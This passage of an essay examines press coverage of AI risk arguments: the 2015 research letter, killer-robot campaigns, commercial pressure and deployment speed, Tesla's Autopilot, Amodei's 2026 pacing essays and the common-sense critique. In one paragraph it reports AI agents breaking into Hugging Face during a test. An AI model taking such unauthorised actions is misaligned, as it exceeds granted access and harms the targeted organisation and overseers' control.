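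The alien comparison is an argument that readers could consider, though it is open to challenge because it assumes that the arrival is certain and the date roughly known. Most of what circulated afterwards, however, was a pair of short remarks. Oregon State University (2015) printed both in a single sentence: Hawking's warning that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race" and Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat". The same sentence describes Bill Gates as "concerned about super intelligence", a much milder statement that sounds more alarming beside the other two.

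Hawking's remark was about "full" AI, which nobody had built. Without the word "full", a headline such as "AI could end the human race" also covers the speech recognition on a reader's phone. Musk's longer statements were more conditional too. In January 2015 he spoke of a "range of negative outcomes", some of them severe, and said that "you can construct scenarios" from which civilisation does not recover.

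The emphasis on celebrities also hid who else was worried. One of Hawking's three co-authors was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook. Anyone who knew only the short quotation could dismiss the warning as a physicist straying outside his field. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) made that complaint. It called Hawking and Musk "the collective voice of AI panic" and suggested that hurried editors liked them for their ready-to-use quotations.

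### The research letter of January 2015

The letter that provoked this complaint was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute, a group co-founded by Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark among others, released it after about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico. The letter does not contain the word "superintelligence" or predict human extinction. Its plainest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It suggests that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and recommends research into reaping its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

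*Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), published by the technology site CNET, first assured readers that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was decades away, then described experts preparing for the time "when -- not if -- machines become smarter than people". The letter contains no such prediction. Statt also turned the letter's recommendation into a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond human control. But the article quoted the letter accurately, including its line about huge potential benefits, so readers could see that the letter and the headline were about different things.

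Cecilia Tilli, who had signed the letter, explained its contents in Slate and listed two similar headlines, "Big Science Names Sign Open Letter Detailing AI Danger" and "AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds" (Tilli, 2015). The computer scientist Littman (2015) complained in *Rise of the Machines* of "harrowing headlines" and picked out "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence".

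*AI Magazine* later listed the letter's earliest signatories in the order they had signed. Russell was first, followed by Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, and Horvitz. Musk was 37th and Hawking 46th. But World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015), published two days after the letter, named Musk and Hawking first and soon turned to science fiction about machines conquering humanity. Editors thus attached Musk's and Hawking's earlier warnings to the letter, although it did not contain them.

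Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, complained to Popular Science that newspapers went for the "really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". A nearer problem, he said, was that a mortgage company's learning system, for example, might violate an applicant's privacy by digging too far into personal data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, told the magazine she was alarmed that journalists had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

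Popular Science pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had interviewed anyone who helped write the letter. This is a fair criticism, though the organisers had invited no reporters to Puerto Rico and would not release a full list of attendees. But the magazine went too far when it accused journalists of lying. A research document attached to the letter did discuss superintelligence, and the signatories included people who had spent years warning about it. After Musk announced $10 million for the institute's research the same week, the magazine added a note admitting that it had "underplayed" the institute's interest in the subject.

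The bland wording was probably deliberate. It let people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the fear silly sign the same letter, and almost 7,000 had signed by the time *AI Magazine* went to press. It also kept reporters from learning from the letter what any particular signatory feared.

### Killer robots

Newspapers that wrote about "killer robots" were repeating an alarming phrase that campaigners against autonomous weapons had supplied. Human Rights Watch put it in the title of a report in November 2012, and activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London the following year. The phrase is fairly accurate for a machine that selects people and shoots them, although it makes most readers picture a robot with legs.

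The second open letter of 2015, published in July, concerned these weapons. *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* (Sailhan, 2016), an agency story on the Davos meeting the following January, reported that some 1,000 signatories had called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They warned of an arms race and of such weapons reaching violent extremists, and thought the technology feasible within years. The story included a photograph of Hawking, the only person it identified as a signatory.

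The story also included a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator, with a caption about AI and killer robots bringing "the end of humans". As Sailhan summarised it, the letter was about what governments and extremists might do with weapons that worked as intended. The caption merged this with the fear that machines would exterminate everybody. Russell, speaking at Davos, had defined his subject as weapons that can "locate and attack targets without human intervention". A third photograph, of a South Korean sentry robot pointing its machine gun at a pretend intruder in 2006, fitted that definition much better.

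### What Dietterich and Horvitz objected to

Two signatories of the research letter, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), gave their own view at the end of January in a short essay, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In its best-known sentence, they place AI doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", but in the next they call for a great deal more work on the real risks.

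The trade site ITPro presented Horvitz as quarrelling with Hawking and Musk in *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*, although he had signed the same letter as both of them that month.

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about superintelligence, also posted an extract that stopped just before the "However". After another user protested that it gave a false impression of the essay, the contributor restored the missing text and changed the heading, which is now *(misleading title removed)*.

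Dietterich and Horvitz published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), in a computer science magazine that October. They had dropped the science fiction sentence. They now wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits on computation, but that nobody had studied the question formally. They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, even if the risks seemed small and distant.

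They saw more urgent risks in programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. As an example of a machine being too literal, they imagined a passenger telling a driverless car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and the car driving at 125 miles an hour. Wiener's game-playing machine has the same fault. They wrote that many superintelligence scenarios were variations on this theme, so they did not regard near and distant dangers as entirely separate.

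The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, presented the article as a reflection on anxieties about AI "in public discussions and media". Dietterich and Horvitz observe that those warning of human extinction came "mostly from outside of computer science" and that troubling scenarios about literal-minded machines had appeared in the press, but they do not accuse reporters of distorting anything. Selman's remarks to Popular Science are much better evidence that researchers resented the coverage.

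### Why the Terminator kept appearing

Even calm articles ran with frightening pictures. Toby Walsh, another signatory, discussed the research letter in a measured piece, *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015), which a science news site illustrated with a Terminator mural. In print, the October article by Dietterich and Horvitz had a photograph of Google's driverless car, but the web edition, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, opens with HAL's camera eye. The Irish Times' *Web Log* column on the article starts with humanity's fear of "the rise of the robots" and immediately mentions *2001*.

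The Practical Ethics post gives several reasons. The contrast between staid old Cambridge and the wild future threats it studies makes a good story, whether or not anyone takes the threats seriously. Illustrators need an image readers already know, and the best-known image of automation gone wrong is the Terminator. News organisations copy one another and distort the story a little more each time. Journalists also read the news, and they form their own idea of the subject from the pictures. This explanation is better than the one in Popular Science because it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

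The picture contradicts the argument beneath it, because Price said that the machines would not be malicious, and a Terminator is. Readers who accept the film's version of the problem will look for a way to defeat hostile robots, or will decide that nobody would be stupid enough to build them. Price's argument, like Dietterich and Horvitz's, leads instead to the questions of how engineers choose a machine's goals and how anyone would notice a mistake.

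The film also makes the subject easy to laugh at. According to Practical Ethics, people apply a "silliness heuristic", dismissing a claim without examining it because it looks like other silly claims. For example, The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, written by an English professor who studies superheroes, congratulated the Cambridge centre on looking sillier than he did, because it was taking "James Cameron's robot holocaust seriously". None of the centre's three founders had claimed that the film would come true.

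### Whether the alarming stories did any good

The usual defence of such coverage is that it made people notice a question they had ignored. Dietterich gave this some support in an Oregon State news release, Stauth (2015), *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*. He thought breakdowns and cyberattacks were more likely than machines running amok, but he welcomed Musk's $10 million. He said the risks of AI had long been discussed mostly "in a few small, academic circles". Reporters asked him for articles and interviews throughout 2015, and he used them to talk about the risks he considered realistic.

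The Cambridge centre's founders announced it in April 2012, and LessWrong carried the news. In November, a LessWrong contributor wrote *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) and admitted to having first heard of the centre within the past hour. If the quiet announcement missed someone who followed the subject, it presumably missed nearly everyone else. Practical Ethics likewise argues that researchers could avoid ridicule by talking about "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but that nobody would then care about the results.

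Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Musk's donation came within days of the headlines about the letter, but he had followed the subject for some time and had signed the letter himself, so the headlines probably did not prompt it. Some of the 7,000 signatories may have heard of the letter from the news, but *AI Magazine* did not record how they found it. AAAI still links to Markoff's story from its page about the panel, which suggests that the association was not too embarrassed by the story to share it.

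Selman feared that superintelligence was drawing attention away from more immediate problems. That would be serious, but article counts don't really support his fear, since few of the paragraphs about AI in *The New York Times* mentioned loss of control. Researchers probably overestimated how common extreme coverage was because they noticed the headlines about themselves.

The ridicule is better documented, although a mocking blog post is evidence of only one writer's reaction. Price had hoped that Cambridge would give these risks "prominence and academic respectability". The Terminator headlines made the risks much more prominent but probably somewhat less respectable. Nobody surveyed the same readers before and after the coverage, and polls became more common only after 2014.

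Even if the publicity was worth having, it did not depend on the errors. Hui opened the Associated Press story with the bold question of whether computers could take over the world, and still included Price's point that the machines would not be malicious.

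## The arguments about commercial pressure and speed of deployment

The warnings described so far were mostly about what a machine might do once it existed. The arguments about commercial pressure and speed of deployment are about the people who release machines and how soon they release them. Journalists often treated these two arguments as one and left out steps, so their articles are easier to judge after seeing the full arguments.

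### What each argument has to assume

The commercial pressure argument has three premises:

1. The firm that releases a machine first takes customers or investors from its rivals.
2. Safety work takes time, so a careful firm releases later.
3. When the machine fails, part of the harm falls on people outside the firm.

The conclusion is that firms release machines earlier than they would if they had to pay for all the harm. Without the third premise, competition would only make firms quick. Suppose another month of testing would cost a firm £10 million in sales but prevent an average of £15 million in accident damage. The test is worthwhile overall, but if victims and taxpayers would bear £9 million of the damage, testing saves the firm only £6 million, so it skips the test. Competition matters because it raises the cost of waiting. A firm with no competitor might lose only £2 million in sales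 that month, and would then run the test.

The deployment speed argument has different premises:

1. Machines spread faster than testers, lawmakers and the public can react.
2. An error can therefore affect a great many people at once, or run its course before anyone can stop it.
3. Nobody can fully repair some of the resulting harm.

The conclusion is that rules should be in place before the machines are deployed. The argument doesn't depend on greed, and would apply equally to a charity that put an untested robot in every hospital. But it also assumes that waiting for the rules would do less harm than the machines would, which the premises don't support.

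### Bill Joy in *Wired*

The best-known early version of both arguments came from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) told readers of *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) might make humans extinct. He thought these technologies were different because their products, unlike a bomb that explodes once, could copy themselves.

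Joy's argument about commerce takes up only a few sentences. He wrote that governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in their own laboratories, whereas corporations were developing the new technologies under "competitive pressures", and that "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". He did not name a company that had cut a test short, or say that testing slows a firm down. He came closest when he described his own twenty years of trying to make computers reliable. Computers were "not nearly there yet", he wrote, and he concluded that engineers overestimate their ability to design things.

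Joy made his best point about who bears the harm in a footnote quoting David Forrest, a writer on nanotechnology. Forrest considered strict liability, under which a firm pays for damage whether or not it was careless. He argued that no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so under this rule none should ever start developing the technology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he did not find comforting.

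Joy was more emphatic about speed. He wrote that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and that the last chance to assert control was approaching. His remedy went further than writing rules first. He wanted "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international treaties of 1972 and 1993. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for commercial technologies, since inspectors would need access to company secrets.

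John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied to Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw a nuclear apocalypse. The comparison casts doubt on Joy's timetable. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything, was quite likely within twenty years, and he expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within ten. Neither happened. The delay weakens his argument about speed, because lawmakers have more time when a technology arrives late, but it has much less effect on his point about competition, which doesn't depend on a date.

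### Military robots and driverless cars

Ten years later, in January 2010, the British columnist Johann Hari wrote about military robots that were already in use, in an article that Common Dreams republished as *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy*. To show how quickly they had spread, he wrote that American forces had no robots when they invaded Iraq in 2003, 2,400 by the end of 2005, and 12,000 by the time of the article, "with barely anyone back home noticing".

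The figures show that robots were spreading quickly, but not that robots making their own decisions were. Hari opened by announcing that the autonomous killer robot had arrived, then acknowledged a few paragraphs later that a soldier with a control panel operated most of the robots. He also reported 33,000 missions a year, fewer than three per robot. He gave no source for the claim that 4 percent of American factories had major robot accidents each year.

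Hari's explanation of how armies would come to use autonomous weapons is much better. Insurgents kept finding ways to block the radio signal, which shut the robot down, so the military was programming robots to make their own decisions once they lost contact. On this account, engineers solving a practical problem could lead to machines killing unsupervised, without anyone having to choose that as a policy. Hari wanted governments to ban such weapons, as they had banned blinding lasers and poison gas.

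*The Economist* started from a similar observation but rejected a ban. In June 2012 it put robots on its cover and published a leading article, *Robot ethics* (2012), subtitled "Morals and the machine". Innovation Toronto's *As robots grow more autonomous, society needs to develop rules to manage* reprints the part about how far the machines had spread. Google's driverless cars had covered more than 250,000 miles, and Nevada had become the first state to regulate trials on public roads. *The Economist* thought robots could do far more good than harm, but that society had to work out rules and "get going fast", a phrase preserved in the blog post *RoboEthics* (2012). It argued that settling the moral questions early would make the benefits easier to enjoy, and so used the speed of deployment, usually a reason to slow down, as a reason to clear the way.

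The Economist proposed three "laws for the laws of robotics":

- Legislators should settle whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault when a drone strike goes wrong or a driverless car crashes. To make that possible, machines should keep detailed logs that explain their decisions.
- Where engineers build ethical rules into a robot, its judgements should seem right to most people.
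- Engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers should work together.

The first proposal addresses the third premise of the commercial argument. If nobody can prove whose fault a crash was, the victim bears the cost, and a log would let a court shift that cost to the firm. The leader writer noticed that this requirement might rule out artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, because it is hard to explain how they reach their decisions. Neural networks have since become the basis of nearly all advanced AI, so a strict version of the rule would have stopped a great deal of useful work, which is a fair warning about making rules early. A critic writing for Telos Press misread the passage, quoting it as if the law would require neural networks, and objected that more sophisticated technology would hardly make machines less autonomous.

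Commercial pressure is nearly absent. The only hint is a remark that engineers "need to reassure society that they are not taking any ethical short-cuts". A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Robot ethics link*, found this wording awkward because engineers ought to get the ethics right for its own sake, not to reassure anyone. The further, commercial argument is that an engineer whose employer is racing a rival may have little reason to avoid the short-cuts.

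That November the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote about driverless cars in "Moral Machines", on *The New Yorker*'s website. He imagined a car on a bridge that must either risk its owner's life or hit a school bus full of children. He thought that giving machines a sense of morality became more urgent as they grew faster and more powerful. But he also predicted that driverless cars would one day be so much safer than human drivers that driving one's own car would be immoral. If he was right, that is a reason to want driverless cars soon.

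### Two warnings from 2014

Stephen Hawking's article of May 2014 is famous for comparing AI to approaching aliens, but it also contains a brief version of the commercial argument. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) wrote that driverless cars and digital assistants were symptoms of "an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments", and later that little serious research on the risks took place outside four non-profit institutes. Together, the two statements suggest that companies were spending heavily on making AI more capable and hardly anything on making it safe. The four scientists didn't connect the statements or explain why companies would behave this way.

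The article in *The Independent* didn't specify who should act either, saying only that "all of us" should ask what we can do. Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes an earlier version that added "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" after "all of us". The difference is small, but industrialists and generals were the people running the races. Max Tegmark's biographical note in *The Independent* also left out that he had helped to found one of the four institutes, which readers might have wanted to know.

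TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* made the arms race the main warning. Its reporter wrote that the AI "arms race" might have dire consequences and that developers might not have fully thought through products such as Siri. The reporter added these points, which are closer to the argument about commercial pressure than anything Hawking and his co-authors wrote.

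*New York Times* columnist Nick Bilton focused on speed in a column that the Taipei Times (2014) reprinted that November. He expected glitches to be small at first, such as a computer that briefly derails the stock market or a driverless car that freezes on the highway after a bad software update, and then to escalate. In one of his examples, a medical robot might decide that the best way to end cancer was to kill everyone genetically prone to it.

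The frozen car is a glitch, but the murderous medical robot is competently carrying out its goal, so it isn't just a bigger glitch. Bilton connected the two by noting that programmers took nearly half a century to stop computers crashing when people checked their email, and asking why anyone would trust them to manage "armies of quasi-intelligent robots". The history only partly supports him. Programmers fixed those computers by releasing them, watching them fail and repairing them, which is a good method when the failures are survivable.

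The only arms race in Bilton's column is between states. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told him that if one state developed autonomous weapons, another would follow, and she wanted treaties in place first. Bilton presented a company as the solution, recommending the example of Google, which had set up an ethics board when it bought the AI firm DeepMind. He ended with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, saying that developers should think about the consequences "way ahead of time". A reader persuaded by the commercial argument would ask what the board could do if its advice delayed a product.

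Bilton's quotation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom also changed meaning when it was repeated. Bostrom had written that a "person of malicious intent" who possessed self-copying microscopic robots might cause the extinction of intelligent life. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked at Oxford, announced the column with a quotation that began at the word "possession" and so left out the person with malicious intent.

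OODA Loop's *Artificial intelligence isn't a threat yet* (2015) excerpts an opinion piece with a shorter and better argument about speed. According to the piece, a machine need not be superintelligent to do a lot of damage if people give it enough power. Its example was stock market flash crashes, in which minor bugs had cost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes. That description fits Knight Capital's losses in 2012 better than the flash crash of 2010, in which the selling program followed its user's instructions. But the argument requires only the observation that mediocre programs were already handling money and would soon be driving cars, not a forecast about intelligence.

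The table shows how completely each text makes the two arguments.

| Text | Rivalry rewards speed | Safety work delays release | Law and debate lag behind | Errors spread or can't be stopped | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Stated | Implied | Stated | Stated | Give up dangerous research |
| Hari, 2010 | Unsaid | Unsaid | Stated | Implied | Ban the weapons |
| The Economist, 2012 | Unsaid | Implied | Stated | Unsaid | Liability laws and logs |
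| Marcus, 2012 | Unsaid | Unsaid | Implied | Unsaid | Teach machines ethics |
| Hawking and co-authors, 2014 | Stated | Unsaid | Stated, about research | Stated | More research |
| Bilton, 2014 | Of states only | Implied | Stated | Stated | Ethics boards and treaties |

All six describe harm to people outside the firm or army concerned. None states outright that safety work delays a firm, perhaps because this seemed too obvious, but that delay is why competition becomes dangerous. Without this explanation, readers can gather from "arms race" that companies are in a hurry, but they have to guess what the companies are skipping.

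### Tesla's beta release

On 14 October 2015 the carmaker Tesla sent a software update over the internet to tens of thousands of cars already on the road. The update let the Model S steer within its lane, change lanes when the driver signalled, and park itself. Tesla called the system Autopilot, labelled the steering function "beta", and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. *Wired*'s headline was "Tesla's Cars Now Drive Themselves, Kinda".

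In the software business, a beta is a nearly finished version that outside users try so that the maker can find the remaining faults. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2016 that Tesla tested every release internally and used the label instead to discourage complacency. In either sense, the driver had at least seen the word. The third premise of the commercial argument is about pedestrians and drivers of oncoming cars, who had not agreed to anything.

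Within days, owners were posting videos of themselves riding with their hands off the wheel, and in some the car veered out of its lane. Musk complained about the videos in November and promised new limits, which Tesla introduced in January 2016.

The release fits the speed argument better than the commercial one. Tesla gave a whole fleet a new ability almost overnight, so an error would have reached every car at the same time, although the January limits reached them just as fast. The law also lagged behind. Nevada and other states had written rules for driverless cars before anyone could buy one, but those rules generally exempted systems that left a human driver in charge, as Autopilot officially did. Tesla may plausibly have hurried because of a rival, but the release itself doesn't show it.

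The sharpest criticism came after a driver in Florida died in May 2016 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, drove into a lorry crossing the highway. In an article headlined "Too Much Autonomy Too Soon", the magazine *Consumer Reports* asked Tesla to switch off automatic steering until it could make sure drivers were holding the wheel. American accident investigators later blamed the lorry driver, the Tesla driver's inattention, and a design that let him stop paying attention for long periods.

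### Whether liability and reputation restrain firms

The usual reply to the commercial argument is that a firm loses money when it causes harm, because victims sue and customers leave. The case of Robert Williams gives this some support, since a jury made the manufacturer of the factory robot that killed him pay his family $10 million. If courts reliably did the same, the third premise would be false and firms would have good reason to run the extra month of tests.

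But courts need someone to hold liable. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro treats liability as a central ethical issue for regulators as machines become more independent of the people who made them. *Law-abiding robots*, an Oxford Martin School commentary on a later European report, gives the example of a neighbour's cleaning robot that breaks a window to take cleaning supplies. Should the owner of the window sue the neighbour, the manufacturer or the robot? *The Economist*'s proposals on fault and logs were meant to settle such questions in advance. Logs would not help in the extreme cases in Joy's footnote, because damages cannot be collected from a bankrupt firm or by a dead plaintiff.

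The Knight Capital failure is a poor example for either side. Through incompetence, the firm left old code on a server and lost $440 million of its own money. It already had a strong reason to be careful, so liability would not have made it more careful. The failure also doesn't show firms passing the harm to others.

Reputation restrains a company only if people know it was responsible, which depends partly on journalists. When they blame a robot or a glitch in a headline, the company avoids some of the embarrassment that is supposed to keep it careful. Business people were also the most common sources in AI news, so reputation was probably a weaker restraint than the reply assumes.

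### What waiting costs

The speed argument faces a different objection, implied by Marcus's prediction. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, more people die each year that the cars are held back to wait for rules. About 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015. Driverless cars that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save 3,500 people a year once everyone used them, but far fewer in the first years, when few people would have one.

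The objection is serious, but someone has to show that the machine is safer, and that takes a lot of driving. Roughly one person died for every 90 million miles driven in the United States. Google's 250,000 miles in 2012 were less than a three-hundredth of that, so even a spotless record would have been almost no evidence of how often its cars would kill people. Tesla's customers supplied far more miles by using the beta version of its automatic steering. In January 2017 the American road safety regulator reported that crash rates in Teslas had fallen by almost 40 percent after automatic steering was introduced. Independent analysts later found that much of the mileage data behind the figure was missing.

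This is a problem for advocates of early release, who need evidence from many miles of driving to justify releasing the cars but need to release them to accumulate those miles. Trials with trained drivers partly solve it. In any case, the objection applies mainly where a machine replaces something people already do badly. The lack of a superintelligence does not kill people in quite the way that road accidents do, although people who expect AI to cure diseases would dispute that.

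### When the rivals are armies

Companies and states compete differently, in ways that matter for the remedy, although the term "arms race" suggests that they compete in the same way. Companies in one country are subject to the same legislature, so a law that requires six months of tests delays all of them equally and no firm loses its place. States have no such authority above them, so they need a treaty and a way to check that the others are keeping it. Carmakers also do not want their cars to injure bystanders, whereas a weapon is meant to harm people outside the army that uses it.

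Joy pointed out that, unlike the physicists who built the atomic bomb, his contemporaries were not in a war against "an implacable enemy", but were driven by habits, desires and the economic system. That should make commercial rivalry easier to slow down than wartime rivalry. It becomes harder when the same technology has both commercial and military uses, as he feared it would, because each government then has a reason to protect its own companies from delay.

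*The Economist* was still repeating its advice in 2019, when it ended *Taming terminators*, a piece about autonomous weapons, with the sentence "As weapons get cleverer, humans must keep up."

### A developer's version in 2026

Both arguments used to come from columnists and now come from the heads of AI companies. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the speed of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

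Amodei (2026) added the commercial argument that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Part of that time would be spent learning what happens inside the models, a difficulty with neural networks that *The Economist* had noted in 2012.

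An admission of commercial pressure from someone at a competing AI company is better evidence than a columnist's suspicion, but the speaker has an interest in the outcome, because a slowdown that binds everybody would protect a company that is already ahead. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible sale of shares. Quartz commented that an earlier essay by Amodei, which called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", also read as a positioning statement. A press profile saved on Readwise describes Anthropic itself hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet while competitors rushed out their own models.

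His remedy takes seriously the commercial argument that a firm loses if it slows down alone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic would take only the first step by itself, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and the third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

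Musk's suggestion would have addressed the concerns in most articles from before 2016, which were about machines in use. It doesn't address the incident that had alarmed Amodei, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test and no customer was using them for the attack. The older arguments about commercial pressure and speed of deployment don't cover a machine that does damage before its release, so Amodei had to shift the complaint from deployment to development. Some coverage made Hugging Face sound like a partner rather than the victim. The Indian Express called the break-in an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment", and Outlook India called it a joint project.

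National rivalry became an obstacle to a slowdown almost immediately. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported the essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and wanted tighter limits on chip exports.

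*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. Amodei has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. If that is right, competition can reward caution, and the first two premises of the commercial argument no longer lead to its conclusion. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees that the effect exists and quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which induces other companies to race, and that its own safety practices are still far from adequate. He adds that a company could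 set a good example just as well from second place.

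## The argument that machines lack common sense

Before 2016, journalists and the experts they quoted often said that machines lack common sense, some as a warning and others as a comfort. This was a claim about what is wrong with the machines, whereas the arguments about commercial pressure and speed of deployment were about how a faulty machine might reach the public.

### What the machines were missing

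Researchers had no exact definition of common sense and mostly explained it through examples. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, the psychologist who wrote "Moral Machines", asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

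In June 2015 Davis and Marcus tested Google Translate by having it translate English sentences into German. It correctly translated "The electrician is working" with a verb meaning "labours" and "The telephone is working" with one meaning "functions". When they put a few words between the noun and the verb, as in "The telephone on the desk is working", it used "functions" for the electrician and "labours" for the telephone. The program had been choosing the verb from the nearby words without knowing what a telephone is, a method that works reasonably well until those words change. Davis and Marcus noted that the service could give different answers minutes apart, so their example shows a weakness but not how common it was.

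The examples of robot failure are imaginary. In one, a robot waiter pours wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. In another, a cleaning robot meets a cat and runs it over, sweeps it up or puts it away on a shelf.

Such mistakes are hard to prevent because, besides a few very common situations, there are a vast number of rare ones. Few texts mention that a waiter shouldn't serve wine on top of a cockroach, so a program that learns from texts is unlikely to learn this. A person can work it out from general knowledge, but nobody knew how to make a machine do the same. Researchers on the Cyc project had been entering everyday facts by hand since 1984 without publishing a systematic evaluation of the result. NELL, a program that gathered facts from the web, had collected 9,047 examples of "amphibian" and none of "poem".

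Davis and Marcus also gave a commercial reason for the slow progress. Software companies prefer projects that pay off at every stage, but giving a program a little common sense is not worth much, because the rare cases cause the trouble. A company could therefore neglect the problem even if it had no competitors.

### The child with the ice cream

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued against arming robots because they lack common sense. He wrote "Robot wars are a reality" for *The Guardian* in 2007, six years before the campaign against killer robots began. In winter 2008, he wrote in the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaigning group, that armies were going to leave decisions about killing to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". In his example, a robot in a war zone shoots a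 child "because she points her ice cream at a robot to share".

Any adult would understand that the girl is offering her ice cream. The robot would have to know that the ice cream is not a gun, and also that children sometimes offer people their food. Better image recognition would help it identify the ice cream but not understand the gesture. Sharkey made a related objection to a US Navy document that proposed to "let machines target machines". He argued that a robot cannot pick out a weapon without also picking out the person using it.

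Sharkey did not compare the robot with a soldier, who might also shoot a child by mistake. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in the same years that robots might behave better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger. Sharkey had grave doubts about the "artificial conscience" that the US Army was considering for its robots. He suspected that the military would promise one to calm opposition to weapons that weren't ready.

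Sharkey objected to giving robots this responsibility, not to clumsy robots as such. He told Scientific American that vehicles carrying supplies without anyone monitoring them were "quite realistic". The magazine then explained that arming them was different because computers still could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene. Machine vision improved enormously over the next few years, which soon made the cow a poor example. Sharkey wanted a ban only until autonomous weapons could comply with the international rules of war, so this improvement weakened part of his case.

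His warning was also a forecast, because it applied to what armies said they wanted next. Most military robots in 2008 were remotely controlled, as he acknowledged, and pilots 7,000 miles away decided when a Predator drone fired.

According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), Sharkey sought media attention, and his press briefing that August led to dramatic coverage. He also attracted ridicule. The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010) describes the girl with the ice cream facing "metal stormtroopers". This replaces a machine that misreads a gesture with an invading army, which is much easier to laugh at.

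### The cat in the oven

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who was first to sign the research letter of January 2015, gave the example of a household robot in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He said that without a good grasp of human values, the robot would do "pretty stupid things". It might put the cat in the oven for dinner if the children were hungry and the fridge was empty.

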